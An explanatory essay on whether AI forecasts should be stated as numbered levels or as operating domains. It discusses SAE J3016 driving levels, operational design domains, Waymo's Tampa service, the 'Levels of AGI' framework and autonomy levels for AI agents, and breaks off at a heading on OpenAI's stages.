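# Forecasting AI Capability by Operating Domain or by Level

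## Levels, operating domains and what a forecaster needs from them

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often name a level. They might predict Level 5 cars by 2030, for example, or "competent" artificial general intelligence by 2028. These levels come from level taxonomies, numbered scales that sort systems by how much they do without a human or by how well they perform. The best known covers driving and is usually cited by its number, J3016. It is the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts in the vehicle and aerospace industries.

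Two very different kinds of driverless vehicle in Tampa, Florida, count as Level 4 on that scale. Since 1971, shuttles on their own guideway have carried passengers between the main terminal of the city's airport and its outlying gates. Since 14 October 2026, anyone in Tampa has also been able to hail a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). SAE International describes airport shuttles and people movers on enclosed courses as Level 4 vehicles that have existed for many decades. Another of its Level 4 examples is a vehicle that serves ride-hailing customers inside a geofenced area, meaning an area with a digital boundary. Journalists use the label in the same way. For example, *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) applies it to Waymo's cars.

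A forecaster can tell from the Level 4 label that the system does all of the driving and brings the vehicle to a safe stop by itself when a part fails or conditions become unsuitable. The people on board are passengers and may sleep. Remote staff may still advise the vehicle when it gets stuck ("remote assistance" in J3016), but they do not drive it. This matters for forecasting the number of driving jobs, because a car that still requires a person ready to take over saves little labour.

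The Level 4 label doesn't specify the setting. The people mover planned for Los Angeles International Airport shows how small that setting can be. LAWA's *Automated People Mover (APM) Train System*, a page from the airport's operator, lists 2.25 miles of elevated guideway, six stations and a top speed of 47 miles per hour. Such systems follow a fixed route, and barriers keep everyone else out. Waymo's robotaxis have a much broader setting. The company's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed with California's regulators, covers freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at every speed limit, by day and by night, in rain and fog. It excludes driverless trips when snow or ice has built up widely on the road, and it applies only inside a mapped area.

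A lower-level system can be harder to engineer than a higher-level one. SAE International points out that Level 4 is easier to reach on an enclosed course, and that a Level 3 system that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is significantly harder to build.

### The six driving levels and the operational design domain

J3016 assigns levels according to how the person and the system divide the work of driving:

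- Level 0, no driving automation: a human does all of the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- Level 1, driver assistance: the system either steers or controls speed, and the driver does the rest.
- Level 2, partial automation: the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and supervises.
- Level 3, conditional automation: the system does all of the driving in certain conditions, and a person must take over when it asks.
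- Level 4, high automation: the system does all of the driving in certain conditions and handles its own failures.
- Level 5, full automation: the system does the same wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive.

The "certain conditions" are called the operational design domain (ODD), the set of operating conditions in which a driving system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". The ODD can include limits on weather, geography and time of day, and can require certain road or traffic features to be present or absent. All of these conditions have to hold at once. A car that can handle rain and darkness inside its mapped district is outside its ODD one street beyond the boundary, even in clear daylight.

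ODDs differ considerably between companies building similar vehicles. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* lists the places, hours, weather and speeds the state has approved for each company. In a copy from May 2025, WeRide could drive in San Jose and Santa Clara, only in daytime and at up to 50 miles per hour. Zoox could drive at any hour, but only at up to 40 miles per hour in Foster City and 45 on a few streets in San Francisco. Regulators elsewhere want the same information. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the ODD by geography, roads, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles*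 (2026). Under J3016, a description must include both a level and an ODD to be accurate.

### Operating domains for AI that does not drive

The idea of an operating domain does not depend on roads. In *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) studied engineers who define ODDs for driving functions that use machine learning. They started from requirements engineering, the discipline of specifying what a system must do. In that discipline, a requirement that depends on context includes both the behaviour the designers want and the state of the surroundings in which the system must show it. Definitions of context that they collected from earlier work on computer systems include the people present, their tasks, and their beliefs and intentions.

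An AI system's operating domain is the set of tasks, settings and conditions in which it works to a stated reliability. For a system that drafts contracts, the domain depends on the task, such as a standard lease or a merger agreement, and on its tools, since a system that can look up current law can do work that one without access to it cannot. It also depends on the users, because a lawyer will probably catch an invented clause that a tenant would probably miss. The stakes determine how reliable the system needs to be, so one that is right 95% of the time may be inside its operating domain for a first draft but well outside it for a document that somebody is about to sign.

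In driving, the manufacturer writes the ODD down in advance, and Level 3 and Level 4 systems must refuse to operate outside it. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable limit. It will usually attempt the merger agreement as readily as the lease, so outsiders have to measure where its operating domain ends, often after release. Even a written ODD is an imperfect guide to capability. SAE International notes that a manufacturer may narrow it for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, that have nothing to do with what the technology can do.

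### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast is scorable if someone can later compare it with what happened and judge how good it was. It needs an event with a date, a probability, and resolution criteria, which are the written conditions for deciding whether the event happened.

Tampa shows why the criteria matter. Suppose that in 2020 somebody had predicted that Level 4 vehicles would carry the public in Tampa by the end of 2026. The prediction has a date, but the airport shuttles had arguably made it true 49 years earlier. A better prediction would be that by 30 September 2026 the public will be able to hail a car with no human driver on the streets of Tampa. Two careful readers could still disagree about whether that came true. On 2 September Waymo was opening its Tampa service gradually, after tens of thousands of people had signed up for access in Tampa, Denver and San Diego. *Waymo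 expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted Tampa among 14 cities with public access. Six weeks later, after the deadline, Waymo announced that anyone could ride. Good criteria would have specified beforehand whether gradual access counts and whose account settles the question.

The probability makes it possible to grade the forecast by more than right or wrong. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

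Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If the event did not happen, the score is 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for their other probabilities. Checking this takes many resolved forecasts, because a single outcome is compatible with almost any probability.

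In these terms, the question about levels is whether forecasts stated as levels are wrong more often, or are less informative, than forecasts stated as domains. A forecast can be accurate without being useful. A forecaster who gave 99% to "some Level 4 vehicle will be in service somewhere in 2026" would earn a Brier score of 0.0001 and help nobody. Domain forecasts can have the opposite problem of being too narrow. A forecast about one company in one district can resolve cleanly and still give a city planner or an investor little to use. A level covers many places at once and is short enough for people to remember.

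### Three ways a level could mislead

A level could be ambiguous, so that people disagree about whether a forecast came true. SAE International gives people movers as examples of Level 4, but its definition of a motor vehicle refers to public streets, roads and highways and excludes vehicles that run only on rails. A question writer would have to decide whether an airport shuttle on a private guideway counts. Levels also record the manufacturer's design intent, which no set of tests can conclusively verify, so whether a forecast of "Level 5" came true may depend on what a company calls its product.

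Operating domains can be ambiguous too. Heyn and colleagues interviewed 13 people at suppliers, carmakers, a research company and the Swedish Transport Administration. All of them accepted SAE's definition of an ODD but said the industry had no standard format for writing one. One interviewee derived the ODD from the system's intended uses. Another started with a provisional ODD, derived the uses from it, and then adjusted each to fit the other. If ambiguity were the only problem with levels, forecasters could keep them and write better resolution criteria.

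Readers may also infer a fixed order of progress from the numbered levels, although J3016 disclaims any order of deployment. A forecaster who sees Level 2 cars on sale may expect Level 3 next and then Level 4, and extrapolate dates from one level to the next. But developers can instead remove the driver early in a small setting and then enlarge the setting. Heyn and colleagues describe companies keeping automated driving to factory sites, harbours and mines in the hope of applying the lessons to highways. They also warn that the number of situations a vehicle can meet grows formidably in a wider context, so a forecaster cannot infer a date for highways from success in a harbour. Better resolution criteria would make the forecast event clear, but would not correct a date based on the wrong route.

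Finally, a level could fail to show changes in coverage, the share of real demand (trips, tasks, patients) that falls inside a system's operating domain. Coverage can grow from almost nothing to almost everything while the level stays at 4. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of service in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). No level changed, so a forecaster tracking the level would have recorded no progress. In California, most of the written ODD did not change either. Waymo states that, apart from the geographic area, its descriptions of roads, speeds, weather and hours are the same as in the application that the state approved in March 2025. Square miles are only a rough measure of coverage, since a downtown block generates far more trips than the same area of farmland, but they do increase when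 the service grows.

These possibilities call for different remedies, so it matters which of them actually occurs and how much damage it does.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

The texts of the taxonomies are enough to determine what a level commits a forecaster to and whether the level numbers were meant as a sequence, but not how people read those numbers in practice.

The record of past forecasts comes closer to a direct test because it includes outcomes, but it is easy to misread. UN News notes that the global driving rules arrived a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed. This suggests that the predictions were too optimistic, but it is weak evidence against forecasting by level, because "widespread" is neither a level nor a domain. Any comparison of the two forms also has to account for difficulty. Level 5 is much harder to achieve than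 a taxi service in one city, so forecasts of it could fail more often even if the wording did no harm. An executive with cars to sell and an independent forecaster may also choose different wordings and have different reasons for optimism. The cleanest comparison would have the same forecasters give probabilities for the same future in both forms.

Histories of real services are evidence about the supposed order of progress and about coverage. They can show whether companies moved up the levels one at a time or stayed at one level and enlarged the domain. They can also show which conditions companies relaxed first. But there are few companies, and the ones that survived have left the fullest records.

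For AI outside driving, the usefulness of a level depends largely on how well performance in one kind of work predicts performance in another. Statisticians look for a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. If one strong factor underlies performance on most tasks, a single number is a good guide to performance on untested tasks, and a level loses less information than the Tampa example suggests. If performance is uneven, forecasters need to name the task. In either case, test scores only partly predict where people will use a capable system, because permits, cost and liability also affect that decision.

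## What the driving levels say, and do not say

The current edition of J3016 dates from April 2021. Most of its 41 pages define terms or qualify the six short descriptions that people usually quote. SAE International and ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, began revising their joint text in August 2023.

SAE International assigns levels to driving features rather than to vehicles, and this affects many forecasts. The same car may have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 feature that parks the car after the driver has got out. Its level at any moment is the level of the feature in use. A forecast that "Level 4 cars will be on sale by 2030" could therefore come true because of a parking feature, though the forecaster probably did not mean that.

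### How a feature gets its level

J3016 bases its levels on the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to objects and events in traffic. The task excludes choosing a destination or departure time. A system is Level 1 if it steers or controls speed, Level 2 if it does both at once, Level 3 if it also watches the road and responds to it, and Level 4 if it also handles its own failures. A system that does all of this without being limited to an ODD is Level 5.

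Only the fifth question concerns operating conditions, and it has two possible answers. In SAE International's summary table, the ODD entry for every level from 1 to 4 is "Limited". SAE International describes the division of roles as "orthogonal" to the conditions, meaning that either can change without the other. For example, a manufacturer could build cruise control for high speeds only, low speeds only or all speeds, and the driver's role would be the same each time. For simplicity, the taxonomy "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels". J3016 gives less detail about conditions than about roles because so many different features can exist at one level.

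SAE International calls the combination of a level and an ODD a "usage specification". Its examples include a Level 4 vehicle that operates at low speeds in designated urban centres and a Level 3 feature for heavy traffic on designated freeways. Every level except 0 and 5 needs an ODD. A forecast of "Level 4 by 2030" therefore omits half of the usage specification, the ODD.

The idea of an operational design domain (ODD) became more prominent over time. The first edition of J3016, in 2014, used the term "driving mode" instead. SAE International later dropped that term as imprecise because it left out many of the conditions that make up an ODD. *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (Robohub, 2018), by Brad Templeton, a consultant who worked on Google's early driverless cars, describes a similar change at NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. From 2016, NHTSA's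 documents stressed the roads and conditions in which a vehicle could operate.

### Levels record what the manufacturer intends

A driving level records what a feature is designed to do, so poor performance does not automatically change it. A Level 5 feature remains Level 5 after it encounters a road it cannot handle. Someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving still counts as the person who is ready to take over.

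The same rule applies to prototypes. A Level 4 feature in development is classed as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises every mile. A company can therefore truthfully say it has Level 4 technology on public roads years before it removes the test driver from the driver's seat.

A vehicle with an empty driver's seat may still be Level 3 rather than Level 4. The 2021 edition allows a Level 3 vehicle to have nobody at the wheel if a person elsewhere is ready to take over the driving. If a service relies on such a person even occasionally, it is Level 3. A question writer can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking whether anyone sat in the driver's seat and whether remote staff ever drove the vehicle. Outsiders may struggle to check whether remote staff drove, but the answer depends on how the service operated, not on what the manufacturer intended.

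### The numbers imply no order of deployment

SAE International calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are names, like those of bus routes. A higher level is not necessarily better, more sophisticated or later to arrive. Fractional levels such as 2.5 are also incorrect. A Level 3 feature that can usually stop safely by itself is still Level 3, and calling it "partial Level 4" would be wrong.

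The system's share of the driving does grow with the level, however, because each of the first four questions adds a piece of work. J3016 also gives some support for reading the levels as steps. SAE International took most of them from a 2013 scheme by BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, and says its changes included distinctions that provide "a step-wise progression through the levels". A reader can reasonably conclude that Level 4 automates more of the task than Level 2, but nothing in the text supports concluding that Level 4 is harder to build or will come later.

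### What counts as Level 5

BASt's scheme had no Level 5. SAE International added it for systems without an ODD. A Level 5 system must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled driver could, but only within its own region of the world. It may pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm, on a flooded road or on glare ice.

A Level 5 car may have a geographic boundary. SAE International gives the example of a system that can drive on all roads in the United States but stays out of Canada and Mexico, because the law there forbids it or because expansion would not be profitable. The system can still be Level 5 because the boundary does not come from a technical limit. Two companies' systems could therefore have the same boundary but different levels, depending on the reasons for it. A forecasting question about Level 5 would need to specify the region and who will judge the reason for any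 boundary.

SAE International separates Level 4 from Level 5, and says it is incorrect to call a Level 4 city vehicle "fully automated", because only a Level 5 vehicle would serve someone who cannot drive as fully as an ordinary car serves a driver.

Experts often have a stricter version of Level 5 in mind. Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, do not expect Level 5 for decades, because they take it to mean unlimited driving everywhere, at all times and in every condition. Templeton calls a car that can go literally everywhere "a science fiction goal". They may be right about such a car, but J3016 requires less of Level 5. Two forecasters who disagree about Level 5 could be imagining different vehicles.

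### How the chart spread

Many people know the levels from a one-page chart. SAE International unveiled a revised version on 30 July 2018 to make the standard more consumer friendly, according to *SAE unveils new consumer-focused graphic for J3016 automated-driving standard* (Brooke, 2018). The trade publication Heavy Duty Trucking said the chart uses blue and green to separate technologies that need human supervision from those that do not, and gives a short description and examples for each level. It also reported that the US Department of Transportation's use of the six levels in federal policy had made J3016 the de facto global standard.

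The 2021 revision changed the standard's text much more than the chart. SAE International added trademark guidance to the graphic but did not change its 2019 description of the levels. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) also reported that the chart had not changed. The full document states on page 36 that the levels imply no order of deployment.

Even standards professionals describe the levels as a rising scale. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) wrote on its blog that the degree of automation "increases on a gradient" with the levels. This is defensible as a description of how much of the task the system performs, although "gradient" is an odd word for levels that cannot be fractional.

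Level 3 is especially hard to summarise. Besides taking over when the system asks, the person must react to an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre, even if the system gives no warning. Philip Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, says that the chart oversimplifies this level in a subtle but critical way. He wrote on his blog that J3016 never describes Level 3 as "eyes off road", according to Popular Science's *The 6 terms you need to know to understand self-driving cars*. But he also finds that carmakers generally use "Level 3" to mean that drivers can look away for a while, and that some expect the car to stop safely if the driver fails to respond. A forecast of "Level 3 by 2028" could therefore refer to products that differ considerably in what the driver must do.

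### What people understand by the levels

Tests of public understanding have mostly been about who is responsible for the driving. In *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues (2018) used surveys to compare the six levels with a scheme they had designed for consumers, and found that their scheme had mixed benefits. *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a review of J3016 and its critics by Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), reports that a later paper by Seppelt's group found only Levels 0 and 5 were clear to consumers. The group found that "assistive driving" was easier to understand than "driver assistance", but found no ideal names for Levels 2, 3 and 4. This suggests that better wording can help a little, but that the middle levels are hard to understand whatever they are called.

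Another survey is better evidence of confusion among the specialists who wrote it than among drivers. J.D. Power, a research group at MIT and an education group called PAVE asked people to choose among seven definitions of a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle". People who thought they knew more about the technology scored worse. But Koopman argued in Streetsblog's *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) that the question misused J3016. SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" and says that Level 4 is not "fully automated", yet the survey marked a description of Level 4 as correct. Koopman doubted that the average consumer could get this right if experts in surveys, technology and education could not.

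Other findings show that confusion is widespread, but not that the levels caused it. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Harms and others in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, though no car with a Level 3 system had reached the European market at the time. Product names are another likely cause. The same study found that drivers felt less responsible for safety when a system's name contained "auto" rather than "assist", and a 2019 review found the word "pilot" in the names of Level 2 systems in four vehicles out of ten. Kim and colleagues also found that the owner's manuals for six Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, used brand names and left out the levels.

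Researchers surveyed 1,212 owners of cars with driver assistance and found so many willing to look away from the road or do something else that they suspected owners did not fully understand the technology. *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, cites this as a sign that manufacturers sell drivers the fantasy of being a passenger.

These results matter for road safety, but they are only indirect evidence about forecasting. A person can be wrong about who is responsible at Level 2 and still have sensible expectations about what comes next. To test whether the levels distort forecasts, researchers would need to ask people what they expect to follow Level 2, or how large an operating area they imagine when they hear "Level 4".

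### The critics

Many critics think the levels present progress as a ladder. According to Kim and colleagues, Stayton and Stilgoe made this argument in 2020, saying J3016 implies that automation increases in a straight line, that it directly replaces human tasks and that more of it is better. They also objected that J3016 leaves out the environments, infrastructure and uses that matter when a system goes into service. SAE International's caveat answers the charge that the levels are literally a ranking. Kim and colleagues respond that people still treat them as one, and they suggest that future schemes avoid numbers.

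Templeton makes the historical case. When NHTSA published its first list of levels, none of the higher stages existed, and even Google had not decided what to build. Templeton sees three errors in the approach:

- It defined vehicles by what the human does, as people once defined the "horseless carriage" by its missing horse.
- Its numbers predicted that companies would build the levels in order.
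- It treated driver assistance as the foundation of driverless cars, although most driverless-car companies used little or none of it.

Templeton says the first vehicle in commercial service was a low-speed shuttle with no driver controls, which would count as Level 4. Tesla's Level 2 Autopilot came later and used entirely different technology. Prototypes that would count as Level 4 had completed a desert race in 2005 and an urban race in 2007. Templeton helped persuade SAE International to add the statement about ordering to its second edition, and considers it "very good, but not enough".

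This history weakens the case for using the levels to predict dates. Templeton also claims that the levels played a small part in fatal Tesla crashes, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The claim relies on a plausible story about drivers who believed they had "almost a robocar", and Templeton gives no data to separate the effect of the levels from that of Tesla's marketing.

Some carmakers planned to move up the levels in order, although Koopman (2024), in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, repeats that the levels "were never intended to be a deployment path". In a 2022 post, written after the driverless-car company Argo AI closed, he predicted that carmakers would describe their plans as a climb from Level 2 to 3 to 4, "which has been their narrative all along". He expected the climb to be difficult because drivers pay less attention as the car improves. If a car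 makes 100 left turns correctly, its driver may not be ready to intervene on the 101st.

*Unsafe At Any Level*, written by researchers who study how people work with automation in aviation and the military, extends this point about attention to the whole approach. It describes Level 2 as "leftover allocation", in which engineers automate whatever they can and give the person the rest. The person must then monitor the system for long periods and take over at once in an emergency. Research going back to the 1950s shows that people do this badly. The article compares the driver to a member of a two-person team who never sees the instructions, may have to finish the work without notice and takes all the blame for failure. It also cites Tom Sheridan, who originated the idea of levels of automation in 1978 and later said he had never meant them to prescribe design.

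J3016 imposes no requirements and contains no claim that Level 2 is safe, so much of this criticism applies to the companies and regulators that rely on the levels. The criticism still matters to forecasters, because a level specifies which tasks the person is supposed to perform but not whether people can perform them. To predict crashes or insurance costs at any level, forecasters would need evidence about real drivers.

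### The defence

Defenders say the levels are meant only to make clear who is responsible for what. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, states the most important distinction: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". This applies even when the car steers, brakes and accelerates. Betz and colleagues criticise the levels as a way of comparing technology but keep them as a scale of responsibility because they are well established and essential to the legal framework.

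The shared vocabulary has been valuable too. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, credits the standard with giving engineers common terms and with later addressing the human role more fully. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, defended its generality in an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), saying she wanted to keep it at a high "Constitution" level while other SAE groups wrote more detailed definitions. The magazine's introduction, in SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* (2021), nevertheless called the levels "perpetually controversial".

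Kim and colleagues defend the standard by arguing that SAE International wrote it for experts, not the general public. This is only partly convincing, because J3016's guiding principles include being useful in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse". Koopman, who wrote the *SAE J3016 User Guide* (2021) to correct common errors, complains that even standards and regulations often misquote J3016.

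The legal argument for levels is strongest where nobody disputes a feature's level. A legislator can then write one rule for features that a driver must supervise and another for features that drive by themselves. SAE International lists helping to set the scope of laws among the standard's purposes, although it describes the levels as technical rather than legal.

The defence is weaker where a company benefits from choosing a lower level. Koopman describes a "level two loophole", in which a company testing more advanced technology calls it Level 2 because a person is minding the vehicle. J3016 explicitly rejects that reasoning. But since the level depends on the manufacturer's intention, a regulator may have to show what the company intended to build.

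Koopman's remedy is a test based on behavior that anyone can observe. If a Level 2 feature can also turn at intersections or take exit ramps, he would call it "Level 2+" and regulate it like Level 3. He also notes that the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which lets drivers look away in slow traffic, does not mention the SAE levels. Lawmakers can evidently assign responsibility without them. Seven European experts at a 2023 workshop held by Kim and colleagues likewise described policymakers moving from levels to specific features when they draft detailed rules.

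### Proposed repairs

Critics have proposed many replacements and additions. Some make the human role clearer, while others add the missing conditions.

| Proposal | Categories | Conditions it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Koopman's operating modes (Koopman) | Assistive, supervised, automated, autonomous, road testing | None |
| Euro NCAP and BASt's modes (Kim and colleagues) | Assisted, automated, autonomous | None |
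| Mobileye's four axes (Betz and colleagues) | Eyes on or off; hands on or off; driver or no driver; required emergency manoeuvre | None |
| Chen and colleagues' sub-levels (Betz and colleagues) | Level 4-A to Level 4-E | Type of road |
| Templeton's domains (Robohub) | Highway, fast city, slow city | Type of road and speed, with possible subdivisions for snow, rain, crowds, animals and children |
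| Betz and colleagues' code (Betz and colleagues) | SAE level, ODD code and readiness | Country, road users, roads, weather, light and speed |

Schemes that describe only the human role could help a buyer. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, wants terms that both engineers and customers can understand, and it considers the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 unnecessary. But a robotaxi confined to one district and one that covers a whole country could have the same description on all four of Mobileye's axes. Like J3016's levels, these schemes would therefore not show a forecaster how widely a system can operate.

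Chen and colleagues keep Level 4 and divide it by road infrastructure. Level 4-A is for dedicated guideways, 4-B for expressways, 4-C for well-structured roads, 4-D for roads with limited structure and 4-E for disorganised areas. Tampa's airport shuttles would be 4-A, which separates them from the city's robotaxis. A service that uses both freeways and city streets is harder to classify because it spans several categories. People may also read the letters as another ranking, and the categories don't account for weather, operating hours or the size of the service area.

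Betz and colleagues propose the most detailed fix. They reduce the international standard for describing ODDs to a code with five categories and an open field, and put the SAE level in front. For example, US | ★ | H+ | NR | v3 | none describes a system that works in the United States, among all kinds of road users, and on highways, including ramps and construction sites. It drives by day and night and on wet roads, but not in ice, snow or fog, and stays below 60 kilometres per hour.

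They then add a readiness rating, adapted from NASA's nine-step scale for new technology. At steps 3 and 4 a system works in simulation, step 5 requires a complete vehicle, and step 6 requires vehicles on the road. A supervised Level 4 prototype and a commercial Level 4 service would have different ratings, even though classifying prototypes by intention puts both at Level 4.

Even this code loses details that matter to a forecaster. For WeRide's and Zoox's California permits of May 2025, it would record that only Zoox could drive at night, but it would put both companies in the same speed band, between 60 and 130 kilometres per hour, and list both locations as "US" unless someone wrote the cities into the open field.

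Kim and colleagues recommend keeping two layers of classification, as biologists do when they use a genus for the public and a species for specialists. Consumers would see a few driving modes, while experts would use a fuller description that separates the human role from the system's capabilities and ODD. They concede that designing a clearly better taxonomy "is far from straightforward".

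## Levels proposed for general AI and for AI agents

People who want to rank AI of every kind now use J3016's driving levels as a model. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024). It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and divides the route to it into levels. The paper cites the driving levels as a precedent because a standard scale "allowed for clear discussions of policy and progress" on autonomous vehicles. In the forecast "competent AGI by 2028", "competent AGI" means the paper's Level 2.

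They compared nine earlier definitions, from Alan Turing's imitation game to the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and drew six principles from them:

- Define AGI by what a system can do, whatever its inner workings. It needs neither consciousness nor human-like thought.
- Measure both performance (how well it does a task) and generality (the range of tasks).
- Include cognitive tasks, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but do not require physical ones.
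- Count what a system can do in a demonstration, even if nobody has deployed it.
- Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even when these are hard to score.
- Describe the path to AGI, not only the endpoint.

Because deployment does not count, a date for Competent AGI is not a date for its effect on jobs.

### A grid of depth and breadth

The grid has performance on one axis and generality on the other. Above Level 1, performance is a percentile among adults who have the relevant skill. A system that writes English, for example, competes only with adults who are literate and fluent in it. Morris and colleagues placed these systems in 2023:

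| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
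| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

"Levels of AGI" rates depth and breadth separately, which the driving levels do not do. AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists but could do nothing else. ChatGPT could attempt almost any task in text, mostly at a modest standard. A single scale would have ranked one above the other without showing this difference.

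Breadth has only two settings, however, and all driving counts as "narrow". Morris and colleagues expect that a car at driving Level 5 would be a Level 4 or 5 narrow system. Tampa's airport shuttles and its robotaxis would both be in the narrow column, just as they share a driving level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the same complaint and replace the two settings with five levels of generality.

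A single rating also covered very uneven abilities. In September 2023 the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and at getting facts right, so their overall rating was Emerging. Morris and colleagues recommended that developers publish the full mix of ratings. This would have been informative, but it would not have shown which abilities would improve fastest. Mathematics, still a weak area in 2023, produced some of AI's most striking successes three years later.

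"Levels of AGI" shows how hard its thresholds are to apply when it rates DALL-E 2, an image generator. The paper rates it Expert because its images are better than most people can draw, although the paper's own rule is to compare a system with people who have the skill. According to the paper, DALL-E 2 may also be only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write prompts that produce its best images.

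### Which tasks count, and how many

Deciding whether a system is Competent AGI requires a list of tasks and a pass mark, and Morris and colleagues leave both open. They require median performance on "most cognitive tasks", but also expect the eventual pass mark to be "a very high percentage" of a benchmark. A system that reaches the median of skilled adults on 60 out of 100 tasks has passed most of them, but it would fail a 90% rule, which they mention as an example and decline to adopt. Forecasters could therefore disagree about whether AGI had arrived even if they agreed about every test result.

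The choice of tasks also determines how much each field counts. If the list contains ten kinds of legal drafting and one kind of bookkeeping, law counts ten times as much as bookkeeping. Weighting by wages, hours worked or number of users would each give a different result. Morris and colleagues want people from many organisations and disciplines to help choose the tasks, but they do not name a body to settle disputes. They also leave open whether a system must pass certain tasks, such as learning a new skill, regardless of its overall score.

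"Levels of AGI" proposes a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. This is sensible for research, since developers can train a system to do well on a fixed test, but it makes forecasting awkward because the test may change after the forecaster has given a probability. A question writer would have to fix the tasks, the pass mark and the human comparison group on the day the question opens. Those resolution criteria would describe a particular operating domain, and the level name "Competent" would add little.

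### Autonomy as a design choice

J3016 assigns levels by who does the driving. Morris and colleagues similarly rate autonomy, but on a separate scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. They say that greater capability "unlocks" more autonomy but does not require anyone to use it. For example, a driving school would still want a car with no automation even if Level 5 cars were everywhere. They expected full autonomy to become likely only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence.

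The link to capability is looser in Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user, and name each level after the user's role. Their running example is a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI:

- Level 1, operator: the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a page when asked.
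- Level 2, collaborator: they divide the work, and the user can edit the agent's part or take it over.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's preferences and expertise. The user can comment but may have no way to take control.
- Level 4, approver: the agent interrupts only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for something consequential.
- Level 5, observer: the agent delivers the report alone. The user can read its logs and switch it off, and nothing more.

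The model, its tools and the computer it works on are the same in all five versions. A developer could move from Level 2 to Level 4 in an afternoon by removing some requests for consent, without any advance in AI. A system also doesn't need to be capable to be highly autonomous. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that has only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. Such an agent could fulfill a forecast of "highly autonomous agents by 2027", much as an airport shuttle could fulfill a forecast about Level 4 vehicles.

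Feng and colleagues deal with part of this problem by proposing autonomy certificates. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model and tools in a stated environment. If the developer added a tool or moved the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, the certificate would need renewal. This resembles J3016's usage specification, which pairs a level with an ODD.

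Their method for measuring autonomy is less consistent with their definition. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is Level 5. Otherwise they repeat the test with approvals, then with advice, and so on until it reaches that rate. An agent that completes 70% of the tasks alone would be Level 5 if the required rate were 60%, but a lower level if it were 90%. The result therefore depends on the agent's ability, the choice of tasks and the required success rate, as well as on the developer's design.

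The levels are already used to manage risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts them and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. A company needs to know who approves an agent's actions, whether or not this helps predict the next generation of models.

### OpenAI's five stages

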